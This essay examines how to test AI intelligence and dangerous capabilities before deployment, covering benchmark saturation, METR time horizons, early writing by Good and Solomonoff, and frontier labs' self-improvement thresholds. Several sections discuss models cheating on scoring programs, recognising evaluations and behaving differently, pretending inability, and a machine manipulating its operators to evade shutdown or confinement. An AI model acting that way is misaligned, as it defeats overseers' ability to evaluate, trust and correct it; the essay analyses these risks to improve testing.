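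Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, concluded from the trials that the prototype did not measure intelligence properly. They thought it might still be universal, in the sense that very different examinees could take it. Possible reasons for its failure included that it didn't adapt to the examinee, its patterns were too simple and it involved no social behaviour. The lack of social behaviour could be important. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had already cited a study in which children and chimpanzees had very similar skills in dealing with the physical world but children were much better at dealing with others. In the prototype, Good and Evil only repeat their routes, so the examinee has nobody to persuade, deceive or learn from.

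I think the conclusion is right, but it depends on already knowing that people are more intelligent than Q-learning. If the test had compared people with a machine of unknown ability, we might have taken the same scores as evidence that the machine had reached human level. Our expectations become less useful for checking the test as the machine becomes more unfamiliar.

### The examinee and the interface

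Dowe and Hernández-Orallo separate a test's task from its interface, which is how the examinee receives information and gives answers. They mention Kate Allatt, who had locked-in syndrome. People believed she was in a vegetative state until they realised she could spell out words by blinking, an interface that let her show the intelligence she already had.

A fair interface must not give away part of the solution or hide part of the problem. Among fair interfaces, the best score is the most informative about ability, because a low score may only mean that the interface was unsuitable. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo therefore describe a more universal test as one that searches for the highest result over many configurations. This rule is sensible, but the search is open-ended. If no interface has worked so far, the machine may lack the ability or the tester may not have found a suitable interface.

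A recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts AI systems in unfamiliar, game-like environments, all of which people can solve. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (3 September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software for connecting a model to the games, and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

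The foundation considers the lower figure the fair comparison between models, since they were all tested through the same interface. But if the second interface didn't help with the solutions, the higher figure is better evidence of what Astra can do. The lower figure may be more useful for choosing between two models, but anyone deciding how carefully to guard one should pay more attention to the higher figure.

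### Many abilities instead of one

Hernández-Orallo's more recent work measures a set of abilities instead of a single score. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, introduced 18 scales for what a question demands, including several kinds of reasoning and knowledge. A language model rates each question on every scale. The researchers applied the scales to 63 tasks and 15 language models.

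A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model is at level 3 for logical reasoning and level 5 for knowledge of chemistry. It will probably fail a question that demands level 4 reasoning and level 1 chemistry, even if it has passed many chemistry exams. Its average score on those exams would not show this weakness.

The method is much more useful than an IQ score for predicting how a machine will do on a new task, and it doesn't need a population of machines. Sanghi and Dowe's program would have had a high level for continuing series and very low levels for nearly everything else. However, the rater has to understand what a question demands, which is harder to rely on when the question is too hard for the rater. A language model used as a rater may also share the blind spots of the models it is helping to measure.

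The researchers say their scales don't saturate, meaning that the scales have no highest level. But testers still need questions at the higher levels, and recent benchmarks show that these can run out quickly.

### Two benchmarks that ran out

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.50 per cent, according to the April revision of the ARC Prize Foundation's paper. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent in July, and Astra's two scores followed six weeks later. Astra's score on the standard software still leaves some room for improvement, but its score on the other software leaves practically none.

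FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, lasted a little longer. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that the best score was about 5 per cent when the tier launched in July 2025. Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

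The two scores come from slightly different versions of the test. The launch version had 50 problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version with 43, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections probably account for little of the rise from 5 to 97.6 per cent. They still matter because, when a system's answer differs from the official one, the testers have to find out which is wrong, and this gets harder as the system becomes better at mathematics than they are.

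A saturated test also can't distinguish between the best systems. Suppose one system fails one in 100 problems of this kind and another fails one in 1,000. On a test of 43 such problems, they would both get full marks about 62 per cent of the time.

Saturation might not matter for certification. A service that only needs programs able to do school arithmetic can use a test that every good program passes, as can anyone checking for a fixed capability threshold. But saturation is a serious problem for people who want to know how far a system is above the threshold, or how quickly its successors are improving on it.

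### Measuring ability in hours

METR's time horizon has no fixed maximum score. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long a task can be before an AI system's chance of completing it falls to 50 per cent. A system with a two-hour horizon succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the system may take much less time.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent, a small change compared with the sixtyfold rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5. In May 2026, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

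A time horizon can be any number of hours, but METR can only measure horizons within the range of its tasks. To measure a 100-hour horizon, it would need many tasks of about that length, each taking a person two and a half working weeks, and it would have to time several people to get a reliable average. If horizons double every four months, as several recent estimates suggest, a 16-hour horizon would reach 128 hours within a year, and testers would need to have tasks lasting more than three working weeks ready by then.

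In June 2026 METR also found that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol varied with how it scored attempts in which the model cheated, and it did not consider the figures robust. Suppose a model attempts 20 eight-hour tasks, solves eight honestly, passes five by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and fails seven. Its success rate is 40% if the five exploits count as failures and 65% if they count as successes.

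| How the tester treats cheating | Success rate |
|---|---|
| As failure | 40% |
| As success | 65% |
| Leaves those attempts out | 53% |

The model's horizon is less than eight hours under the first rule and more than eight hours under the other two. Counting cheating as failure is right if we want to know how much useful work the model does. But a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, so this rule can underestimate its ability. Leaving out the attempts where it cheated assumes that it would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest, but it may have cheated because they were harder. To settle this, testers would have to fix the flaw and run the tasks again.

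Finding a flaw in a scoring program can take considerable skill, so counting cheating as success also measures an ability, though not the one the task was meant to measure. The anytime test has rules against a few kinds of cheating because Hernández-Orallo and Dowe anticipated them. A more capable examinee is more likely to find a kind that the testers haven't thought of.

### Above the human level

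All of these methods rely on people to time the tasks, write the problems, check the answers or provide the score that counts as normal. They work well up to about the human level, and somewhat beyond it when a machine does the same tasks as people but faster. They work less well when no person can do the task, because then there is no human time to record and perhaps no answer to compare with.

The complexity-based tests were meant to avoid this, since a tester can measure a pattern's complexity without being able to spot the pattern. A computer can generate a series from a long program and keep the program as the answer key. This is still the best reason to take the C-test and its successors seriously. But complexity isn't the same as difficulty, and a very high score might mean only that the machine is good at this kind of puzzle, as it did with Sanghi and Dowe's program.

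Contests work just as well between two machines. Samuel compared two versions of his draughts program by having them play each other. Such a contest shows which version is better, but not how good either is at anything except beating the other. If both have the same weakness, neither may ever exploit it, in which case the contest won't reveal it.

Testers could also use problems whose answers are easy to check. Anyone with a computer can add up the length of a route through two million cities, even if they could never have found the route themselves. Testers can add more cities whenever machines get too good, and they can compare two routes without needing a human record as a benchmark. Mathematics offers similar problems, because a program can check a formal proof that no person could have written.

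These measurements are probably the most reliable available far above the human level, but they cover only abilities whose results are easy to check. Decisions about which research is worth doing, or what to tell a government in a crisis, are hard to check because people struggle to recognise judgment better than their own, especially before they have seen the consequences.

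## The argument for testing before deployment, and the objections

When Good first described the explosion in 1959, he said that it could lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race. He said the outcome would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people. He didn't explain how to give a machine an aim, or how to check that it had the right one.

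### What Good and Solomonoff said about safety

Good wrote in 1965 that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. This is an odd safeguard because, although a docile machine's advice is probably honest, people need advice more when the machine isn't docile, and then the advice may be a trick. People therefore need evidence of docility besides what the machine tells them, and a test might provide it.

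Good's paper opens with "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." The documentary film-maker James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that writers who quote the argument for an intelligence explosion usually leave out this sentence and the condition that the machine be docile. He thinks Good had in mind problems such as war, pollution and the nuclear arms race, which people seemed unable to solve alone.

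By 1970 Good was more worried about control. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes his hope that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980, and his proposal for an association to consider them. Good also explained why people couldn't rely on switching off the power. The machine could recommend its own operators, suggest paying them well and choose older men who wouldn't worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. It could also have its critics ridiculed and, if necessary, imprisoned. The early steps would look like sensible management, so Good concluded that people should watch a machine's "motivation", as they should a politician's.

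In 1982 I. J. Good suggested that people might build an ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve the philosophical problems of making a machine ethical. This proposal has the same weakness as asking the machine how to control it.

Good seems to have lost hope by 1998, when the IEEE Computer Society gave him an award and asked him for a biography. Nobody read it out at the ceremony, but Barrat got a copy from Good's assistant, Leslie Pendleton. In it, Good suspected that "survival" in the opening sentence of his 1965 paper should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

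Solomonoff had worried about the dangers even earlier. According to Grace Solomonoff, as a student in Chicago he called for a conference of scientists on the possibilities and dangers of cybernetics, then the usual name for the study of thinking machines, but nobody responded. His 1967 report on inductive inference discussed how to supervise very intelligent machines. Its abstract, in Solomonoff's *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, compares the problem to dealing with ambitious subordinates and mentions a proposed remedy. The comparison is good because an ambitious subordinate may work well for years to gain promotion, and that work may not show what he will do with more power.

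In 1985 Solomonoff hoped that machines would explain the new technologies they invented. If they couldn't make a technology intelligible to people, he wrote, people would be "foolish indeed" to use it at all. This rule is stricter than the one people usually follow. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it worked, because they had seen that it was effective. Testing can sometimes justify using something that nobody understands, but neither Solomonoff's 1985 paper nor Good's 1962 essay proposes a programme of tests.

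### The argument

People discover many of a product's faults by using it. The argument for testing cognitive systems first is that this would be too late:

1. Machine ability may rise faster than people gain experience with it.
2. Some of the harm that machines could do is irreversible.
3. Tests can reveal dangerous abilities or aims in time to prevent that harm.
4. The tests cost less than the harm they are likely to prevent.

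Therefore, people should test new cognitive systems before relying on them.

The argument also depends on people acting on the results, because a test prevents nothing if the owner deploys a machine that failed it.

### Can experience keep up?

Suppose it takes a year of ordinary use to discover a serious fault in a new machine. If a new version comes out every two years, the designers can correct the fault in the next one. If a new version comes out every three months, people will already be using the fourth successor by then, and all four may have inherited the fault.

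A machine with millions of users may reveal many of its faults quickly, but some effects take time to appear however many people use it. If a machine gives parents slightly bad advice about bringing up children, for example, the harm could take years to notice.

Experience with weaker machines may also be misleading. Muehlhauser quotes von Neumann's suggestion that machines that build other machines have a critical level of complexity. Machines below that level can produce only simpler machines, while those above it can produce more complex ones, and the process can become "explosive". If he was right, people could watch machines design inferior successors for decades, conclude that this would always happen, and then cross the critical level with one modest improvement.

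Von Neumann never measured the critical level. Programs that now redesign other programs improve them gradually, with many failures, which is some evidence against a sharp threshold. But that evidence comes from systems in which the underlying language model was kept fixed.

Rapid self-improvement would make testing more urgent, but there can be a good argument for testing machines that could do irreversible harm even if they improve slowly. Aircraft improve slowly, and people still test them before selling seats, because the lessons of a fatal crash come too late for its passengers.

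### Harm that nobody can undo

Extinction is the clearest example of irreversible harm. In 1970 Good said that a world in which machines had replaced people would have zero value if the machines weren't conscious. He thought this was better than many past human societies, whose value he put below zero because most people in them lived in misery. Even if he was right about those societies, extinction would also remove the chance of a better one, so his comparison doesn't make extinction much less bad.

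Irreversible harm can also come about gradually. Muehlhauser quotes a 1966 argument by a writer named Cade about governments that ask a machine for advice. A government that limits what the machine knows gets worse advice, but one that sets no limits has practically handed the country over to the machine. A country led by a superior machine would quickly dominate the rest, so other countries would have to hand over control too or accept being dominated. Nobody in this scenario decides to give up control permanently, so it isn't obvious when to hold the test.

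Copying can also make harm irreversible. Solomonoff saw an advantage in owners being able to transfer one machine's memory to another quickly. But if someone steals a program that has a dangerous ability, deleting the original does not remove the copies.

One objection is that many mistakes are still easy to correct. If a machine schedules trains badly, the railway can go back to the old timetable. This objection narrows the argument for testing but doesn't defeat it. Machines whose mistakes are easy to reverse need only the testing that any other product gets, and people can save the slow and expensive tests for machines that could gain power, spread copies of themselves or help somebody kill a great many people.

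### What a machine could become

Even if a test shows that a machine lacks a dangerous ability, the machine may acquire it later. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2013), in *On potential cognitive abilities in the machine kingdom*, observe that people usually judge animals, including other people, by what they could become rather than what they are. They formally define potential ability for machines, using its usual meaning of how quickly and how probably something will attain an ability. They give separate definitions for machines that interact with their surroundings and machines that don't.

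For example, suppose two machines fail a test in designing computer chips. With manuals and practice, the first has a 90 per cent chance of passing within a week, and the second has a 10 per cent chance of passing within a year. Their present abilities are the same, but the first has much greater potential ability. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe point out that potential also depends on the environment. Without the manuals, the machines might never learn to design a chip.

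Good's baby Newton machine would be particularly hard to evaluate. It would fail almost every test on its first day, so a tester who looked only at its present ability would declare it harmless.

Letting the machine learn is the obvious way to measure its potential, but doing so creates the ability that the testers are worried about. The test also doesn't show what the machine would learn with more time or a better teacher. A machine that can't design a chip after testers train it for a month may be able to after a company trains it for a year.

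The owners could instead stop the machine from learning once it has passed the test. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe discuss whether people should design machines to be intelligent or potentially intelligent, and the first kind is easier to test. But a machine that no longer learns can still become more able if people give it better tools, as Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. Anyone testing a machine's potential therefore has to consider what people might add to it as well as what it might learn.

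Hernández-Orallo's later work offers some hope of setting limits to a system's potential. According to a review called *The Measure of All Minds* (2017), he argues in his book of the same name that at least one kind of intelligence needs exponentially more resources for each equal gain. If each extra point on a scale required twice as much computing power, a machine given 1,000 times the computing power would gain only about ten points. Testers who expected its owners to buy that much could require it to score at least ten points below the dangerous level.

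A better algorithm could raise the score without more computing power, and the margin would then be too small. It is also hard to say which score is dangerous. The reviewer notes that there is no simple relationship between a steady gain in something like IQ and a machine's ability to dominate the world. He concluded from the book that an explosion is plausible only if people have a lot of computing power that existing programs can't yet use well, but he also came away thinking this is more likely than he had thought before.

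Hernández-Orallo criticised the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of AI, for its lack of rigour. The reviewer replies that Hernández-Orallo prefers rigorous analysis even when it means leaving the most important problems alone. Testers face the same choice, because they can measure precisely how well a machine continues a series of letters but have no comparable scale for whether it would seize power, which matters much more.

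### Testing something cleverer than the tester

Testers can notice a machine's ability even if they can't match it. If a machine opens a safe that no locksmith could open, anyone can see that the safe is open. Tests for dangerous abilities can often work this way, as long as the testers have thought to include a task that would reveal the ability.

Testers can't provide a task for every ability, so they have to infer some abilities from others. This works fairly well in people, because those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, though the correlation is weaker among the most able. *The Measure of All Minds* reports Hernández-Orallo's conjecture that in machines the correlation will strengthen as they become more intelligent. If so, a few tests will show more about an advanced machine than about a simple one, which would help testers when they need it most. It would also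 mean that a machine with many harmless talents probably has some dangerous ones.

Aims are harder to test, because the tester has to interpret what the machine does. A machine that recommends higher pay for its operators might be managing them considerately or following the plan that Good described. If the machine understands management much better than the tester, it can give a convincing reason for the recommendation in either case.

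The test questions may also bias the results. Solomonoff warned that people can inadvertently define a question so that the answer must be badly biased. He meant questions about the effects of social policy, but the same thing can happen in a test. If testers ask a machine to choose the most helpful of four harmless plans, it will choose a harmless plan whatever its aims are.

Vinge thought superior speed alone would make it impractical to confine a machine. Muehlhauser quotes his example of a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over the years, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set him free. During a one-hour meeting with the masters, he would have about 114 years to prepare his answers. The example assumes that the machine wants to get out and that the masters listen to it. If they refused to take its advice,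 they would have little use for it.

The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that building a smarter-than-human machine that shares people's interests requires more theoretical knowledge than building one that doesn't. If this is true, developers may be able to build a powerful machine before they know how to build a safe one. A test might show that the machine isn't safe, but it wouldn't supply the missing theory. Developers might then change the machine until it passed, without knowing whether they had corrected its aims.

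### A machine that recognises the test

Thomas J. Ryan's 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P1*, which Muehlhauser includes in his timeline, describes a program that fakes its own death so it can become more powerful in secret. A machine could spoil a test with less cunning than that, just by behaving differently when it recognises one, as many drivers do when they see a speed camera.

Language models can often recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models a mixture of tests and records of real use, drawn from 61 collections, and asked which were which. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1. Given a random test and a random record of real use, it would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83 per cent of the time. People scored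 0.92. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, so they may well have closed the gap.

The experiment measured whether models could recognise a test when asked to. It didn't show that they do so unprompted, or that they behave differently as a result. A machine with good aims would have no reason to change its behaviour during a test, but testers don't know in advance whether its aims are good.

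Suppose one new machine in ten has a dangerous aim. A test catches 80 per cent of the dangerous machines when they don't recognise it, and wrongly fails 5 per cent of the safe ones. If a dangerous machine behaves perfectly whenever it recognises the test, the results are:

| How often dangerous machines recognise the test | Dangerous machines caught | Chance that a machine is dangerous after it passes |
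|---|---|---|
| Never | 80% | 2.3% |
| Half the time | 40% | 6.6% |
| Nine times in ten | 8% | 9.7% |

In the last case, the testers have learned almost nothing, since the chance was already 10 per cent before the test. The machine's good behaviour looks the same in all three cases, so the testers need to know how often it recognises the test to judge how much evidence a pass provides.

Repeating the test may not help. If each test independently caught 80 per cent of dangerous machines, three tests together would miss fewer than one in 100. But if a machine passes the first test because it recognises that kind of test, it will probably recognise the second and third as well.

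The starting estimate also matters. Good used Bayesian statistics, in which people begin with a probability and revise it as evidence comes in. Barrat reports that late in life Good raised his probability that God exists from zero to 0.1, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. A tester who starts out certain that a machine is safe has the same problem and will blame every bad result on the test.

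Whether a machine recognizes that it is being tested matters less for some tests of ability. Knowing that a safe is part of a test doesn't help a machine open it. But the machine could pretend to be unable to open it, so success is much better evidence of ability than failure is of inability.

### Trying the machine in a simulated world

Chalmers proposed that people create new systems in simulated worlds and let them into ours only if they behave well there. A machine could then make serious mistakes without hurting anyone outside the simulation. Testers could also give it far more power than they would risk giving it in reality, which might reveal how a machine like Solomonoff's ambitious subordinate would behave once it gained power.

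The simulation has to include whatever the machine might use. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell were using an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of the resulting circuits worked as a radio, picking up signals from nearby computers instead of producing its own. A simulation with only the features that seemed relevant would have left out those computers, so this circuit could not have evolved in it. Likewise, a machine may be harmless in a simulated city because the programmers left out something it would have misused.

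Adding detail to the simulation would make the test better, but it would also reveal more about the real world to the machine. A machine that had learned only about simulated people would find it harder to manipulate its testers than one that had studied real people. But if the simulated people were too simple, the test wouldn't show how the machine would treat people.

Chalmers accepted that perfect isolation would defeat the purpose. To learn anything, people have to observe the machine, and what they observe may influence them. For example, if the machine discovers a cure for a disease inside the simulation, they will be strongly tempted to use the cure outside.

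These objections are reasons to treat a simulation as an early test instead of a final one. If a machine tries to take over a simulated city, its owners have very good reason not to deploy it in a real one. Good behaviour in the simulation is weaker evidence that the machine is safe, partly because it may have worked out that the city wasn't real.

### What delay costs

Muehlhauser quotes Samuel Butler's 1863 proposal to destroy every machine before machines became the superior race, a more drastic solution than testing. Most people would think this sacrifices too much, but a long enough programme of tests could mean sacrificing nearly as much.

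Good opened his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depends on the *early* construction of an ultraintelligent machine, which is a serious objection to testing before deployment. If the machine would save people from other disasters, every year of testing leaves them exposed for another year.

Suppose the other dangers have a 0.1 per cent chance of wiping out humanity each year, and the machine would remove them. Suppose also that the machine itself has a 10 per cent chance of wiping out humanity, and that a year of testing would prevent this in 40 per cent of the cases where it would otherwise happen. Testing then lowers the risk by 4 percentage points while the delay adds 0.1, so testing is well worth the delay. But if the machine's risk is only 0.1 per cent, testing lowers it by 0.04 points, which is less than the delay adds, and this supports Good's argument for haste. The two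 effects are equal when the machine's risk is 0.25 per cent.

These figures are invented, but they show where people disagree. Someone who thinks the machine is more dangerous than the problems it would solve should want tests, even fairly bad ones. In 1965 Good seems to have thought the problems were more dangerous, and he seems to have changed his mind by 1998.

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec also argued for speed, although he expected intelligent machines to threaten people's existence. Muehlhauser quotes Moravec's list of other dangers, which includes a deadly virus, a large asteroid and the expansion of the sun. The virus is a good reason to hurry, but the sun won't expand for billions of years, so its expansion doesn't justify skipping a year of testing.

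Delay also does more ordinary harm. About 60 million people die each year. If the medical advances that Good expected from his machine prevented just 1 per cent of these deaths, a year's delay would lead to 600,000 avoidable deaths. Supporters of testing should admit this loss. They can reduce it by running tests while the machine is still in development, or by letting doctors use a narrow version while testing of the full machine continues.

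Competition may be the hardest problem. If one company spends a year on tests and its rival doesn't, the rival may deploy a worse machine first. The careful company has then delayed its own machine without preventing the harm. Good made the same point about countries in a 1998 note. Such competition casts doubt on the assumption that anyone will act on a bad test result.

Still, a test can change what competitors do. Governments may disagree about a danger for years while it is only a theory. If several of them can repeat a test and watch a machine try to take control of a simulated country, they have a shared reason to hold back. This only works if they all trust the test and see the result before one of them thinks it has won.

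### Slow improvement and fast improvement

If machines improve slowly, people need tests less but can rely on them more, because they have time to compare test results with what the machines later do and to replace tests that predict poorly. If a test takes three months and a new version comes out every two years, the owners spend an eighth of the two years testing and use a tested machine for the other 21 months.

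If a new version appeared every month, three successors would already exist by the time the same test finished. The testers would have to choose between testing old machines and delaying the new ones.

Waiting for tests would slow an explosion. In the earlier example, each redesign doubles a machine's ability and takes half as long as the one before. The first takes two years, so an unlimited number fit into four years. If every new machine has to pass a three-month test before it designs the next, ten redesigns take about six and a half years, and there can never be more than four a year. Ability can still grow as much as sixteenfold a year, but it no longer becomes infinite at a definite date.

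The pressure to skip the test grows with every round. The first three-month test follows two years of design work, and most companies would accept that delay. By the tenth redesign, the machine finishes its design work in about a day and a half, but the test still takes three months. A competitor that skipped this test and all the later ones could finish all the remaining redesigns in less than two days.

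The tests would also become less reliable, because the gap between the testers and the machine would double each time. In a talk, Solomonoff compared predicting events after the singularity to guessing what the universe was like before the Big Bang. If he was even partly right, the most valuable tests are those people run before the first machine starts to redesign itself, while they can still compare it with something they know.

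## How developers and governments now test for self-improvement

AI models already help build their successors, so developers have to test them while that work is under way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a policy with capability thresholds, levels of measured ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. Each policy includes a threshold for AI research, but the companies set it at very different levels.

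### Where the thresholds are

The table compares versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (effective February 2026), and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025).

| Policy | Level that triggers action | What follows | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Security controls, and safeguards before deployment | Company leaders, advised by a Safety Advisory Group |
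| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Safeguards during development too | The same |
| Anthropic | AI can replace the company's researchers, or has doubled the pace of progress | An account of the risk in a public Risk Report | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer |
| Google DeepMind | AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past, or can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Tighter security, and a safety review that also covers large internal deployments | Internal safety councils |

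If AI progress became 2.5 times as fast as before, it would pass Anthropic's threshold but reach only half the speed in OpenAI's Critical level. Google DeepMind would have to decide whether 2.5 times counts as "substantially" faster.

OpenAI's speed condition also gives a very late warning. Its example is an improvement like the one from o1 to o3 in four weeks, instead of the roughly twenty it would take at the 2024 pace. If "several months" means three, the company would have built three new generations before it met the condition. A superhuman research scientist might be noticeable earlier, but OpenAI gives no test for recognising one, as a critic complains in *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*. The critic also objects that OpenAI doesn't define safeguards good enough for the Critical level. Another reader had made a similar point about safeguards in *OpenAI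 rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, soon after the 2025 version came out.

Leaving this open has some merit, because in early 2025 nobody had seen a model close to the Critical level, and detailed safeguards for it might have turned out to be the wrong ones. But a company that waits until it has such a model will be writing the rules when delay hurts it most. Fortune (2025) reported that the new version also allowed OpenAI to consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Experts were split over the changes, and some praised OpenAI for publishing the document at all, since no law required it to.

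Anthropic moved away from strict thresholds in February 2026. According to *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of one of its safety documents, the company now puts less weight on whether a model passes or fails a threshold and more on regular reports on the overall risk from all its models. If a new model is significantly more capable, Anthropic must discuss how that changes the last report. Semafor reported at the time that the company had also dropped its promise to pause development when its safeguards were inadequate.

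When the evidence is uncertain, a report works better than a pass mark because the company can explain what it doesn't know. But a report makes it much harder for an outsider to show that the company has broken its commitments.

### The case of Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, along with a long *System Card* (2026) describing how it had tested the model. In the summary, the company gave two reasons for thinking the model was below its threshold for AI research. Opus 5.5 was "far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers", and the company's internal measures did not show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration in the pace of development".

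The word "sustained" excludes a brief spurt. Suppose a company's models used to gain four points a quarter on some index of ability. If they gain eight points in one quarter and four in each of the next three, the pace doubles for one quarter, but the year's total is 20 points instead of 16, which is only 1.25 times the old pace.

"AI-attributable" excludes progress that AI didn't cause. If the models gain eight points every quarter because the company has bought far more computers, the doubling is sustained but not AI-attributable. This is the hardest part to check because it requires estimating how fast the company would have progressed without AI's help, which nobody can observe.

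Anthropic doesn't seem to have thought the acceleration was small. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi recalls that the Opus 5.5 document gave an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times. At 1.5 times, a company makes as much progress in a year as it used to make in eighteen months, while the threshold requires twenty-four months' worth.

The company also relied on a comparison with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and judged Opus 5.5 to be equal or slightly better at AI research. This is a reasonable shortcut if the company judged the earlier model correctly, but small improvements can add up to a large change that no single comparison shows. If each of ten models is 7 per cent better than the last, the tenth is nearly twice as good as the model before the first.

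According to Anthropic, outside testers found nothing to contradict the conclusion. One of them, METR (2026), asked whether Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR had access to the model for ten working days and used five tasks, including a low-budget version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible and a test of reasoning about concepts.

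METR did this work without pay and wrote the first draft of the published summary, which Anthropic then had a chance to edit. METR said it was not trying to verify whether the model complied with any particular threshold. It had ten days with the model and tested it on five tasks, which is not enough to show how fast a company of thousands of people is moving. METR's agreement therefore supports Anthropic's general picture more than it supports the finding about a twofold acceleration.

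### Why the company has to use its judgment

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic's tests of whether a model can do research on its own were no longer very useful. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi reviewed an earlier release and complained that these tests were fully saturated and that the company was "going on vibes".

Developers can instead survey their staff, but METR found serious problems with Anthropic's survey. In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic cited the survey to support its argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and criticised the survey's small sample and the breadth and framing of its questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Its argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before fully automating it.

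METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because it had tested the model itself and nobody had publicly reported Opus 4.6 automating a key area of research since its release. With only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed. Outside review was clearly valuable even though it didn't change the conclusion, because the same bad argument may be used again for a model that poses a greater risk.

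METR could also use evidence that the public couldn't see. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists an internal review of the report and some results of Anthropic's own monitoring for signs of acceleration. Readers therefore can't fully check METR's judgment and have to trust both METR and Anthropic to some extent.

### Eight times the code

The eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's engineers add each day looks much larger than the company's estimate of progress. Kwa, of METR, analysed what the rise might mean for research, and noted that colleagues disagreed with his assumptions. If engineers spent half their time on work other than coding, and couldn't cut that work short, even instant coding would at most double their output of useful code. An eightfold rise therefore suggests either that the other work takes much less than half their time, or that engineers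 now write more code for each result.

To illustrate the second possibility, suppose a research project used to take 100 hours, with 50 spent on coding and 50 on choosing the experiment and interpreting the results. AI makes coding 20 times faster, so the researchers write five times as much code for each project, adding checks, charts and variations they wouldn't have bothered with before.

Coding now takes 50 × 5/20 = 12.5 hours, so a project takes 62.5 hours. In the time one project used to take, the researchers now finish 1.6 projects and write eight times as much code.

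Developers still need computers to run the experiments. If progress depends equally on research work and computing power, and the supply of computers doesn't change, 1.6 times the work makes progress √1.6 ≈ 1.26 times as fast. The eightfold rise in code therefore speeds up progress by only 26 per cent, even with no wasted time or counting errors.

The gap is even larger in the staff's own reports. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives an average productivity increase of about twelvefold among people using the company's best internal model, based on informal polls and interviews in the autumn. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence. If the twelvefold figure were right and the speed of progress had only doubled, each doubling of researchers' productivity would speed up progress by roughly 21 per cent, assuming the relation stayed constant.

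### Seven weeks later

A METR team was examining Anthropic when the company released Opus 5.5. The team worked there from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 employees. On 5 November METR published its finding that the pace had roughly doubled.

The estimate is very uncertain, so it may not contradict the September conclusion even though it appears to. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The figure was 1.9 on Anthropic's own index, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when the analysis included models from other companies.

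The baseline also matters. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own warning that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was 20 per cent higher than the one METR used, a measured doubling in pace would be an increase to only 1.67 times the normal pace.

METR tentatively puts AI's share of the acceleration at 80 per cent. If that is right, AI alone has multiplied the pace by only about 1.7. For AI alone to double the pace at that share, the overall pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one, which is within METR's range but well above its central estimate.

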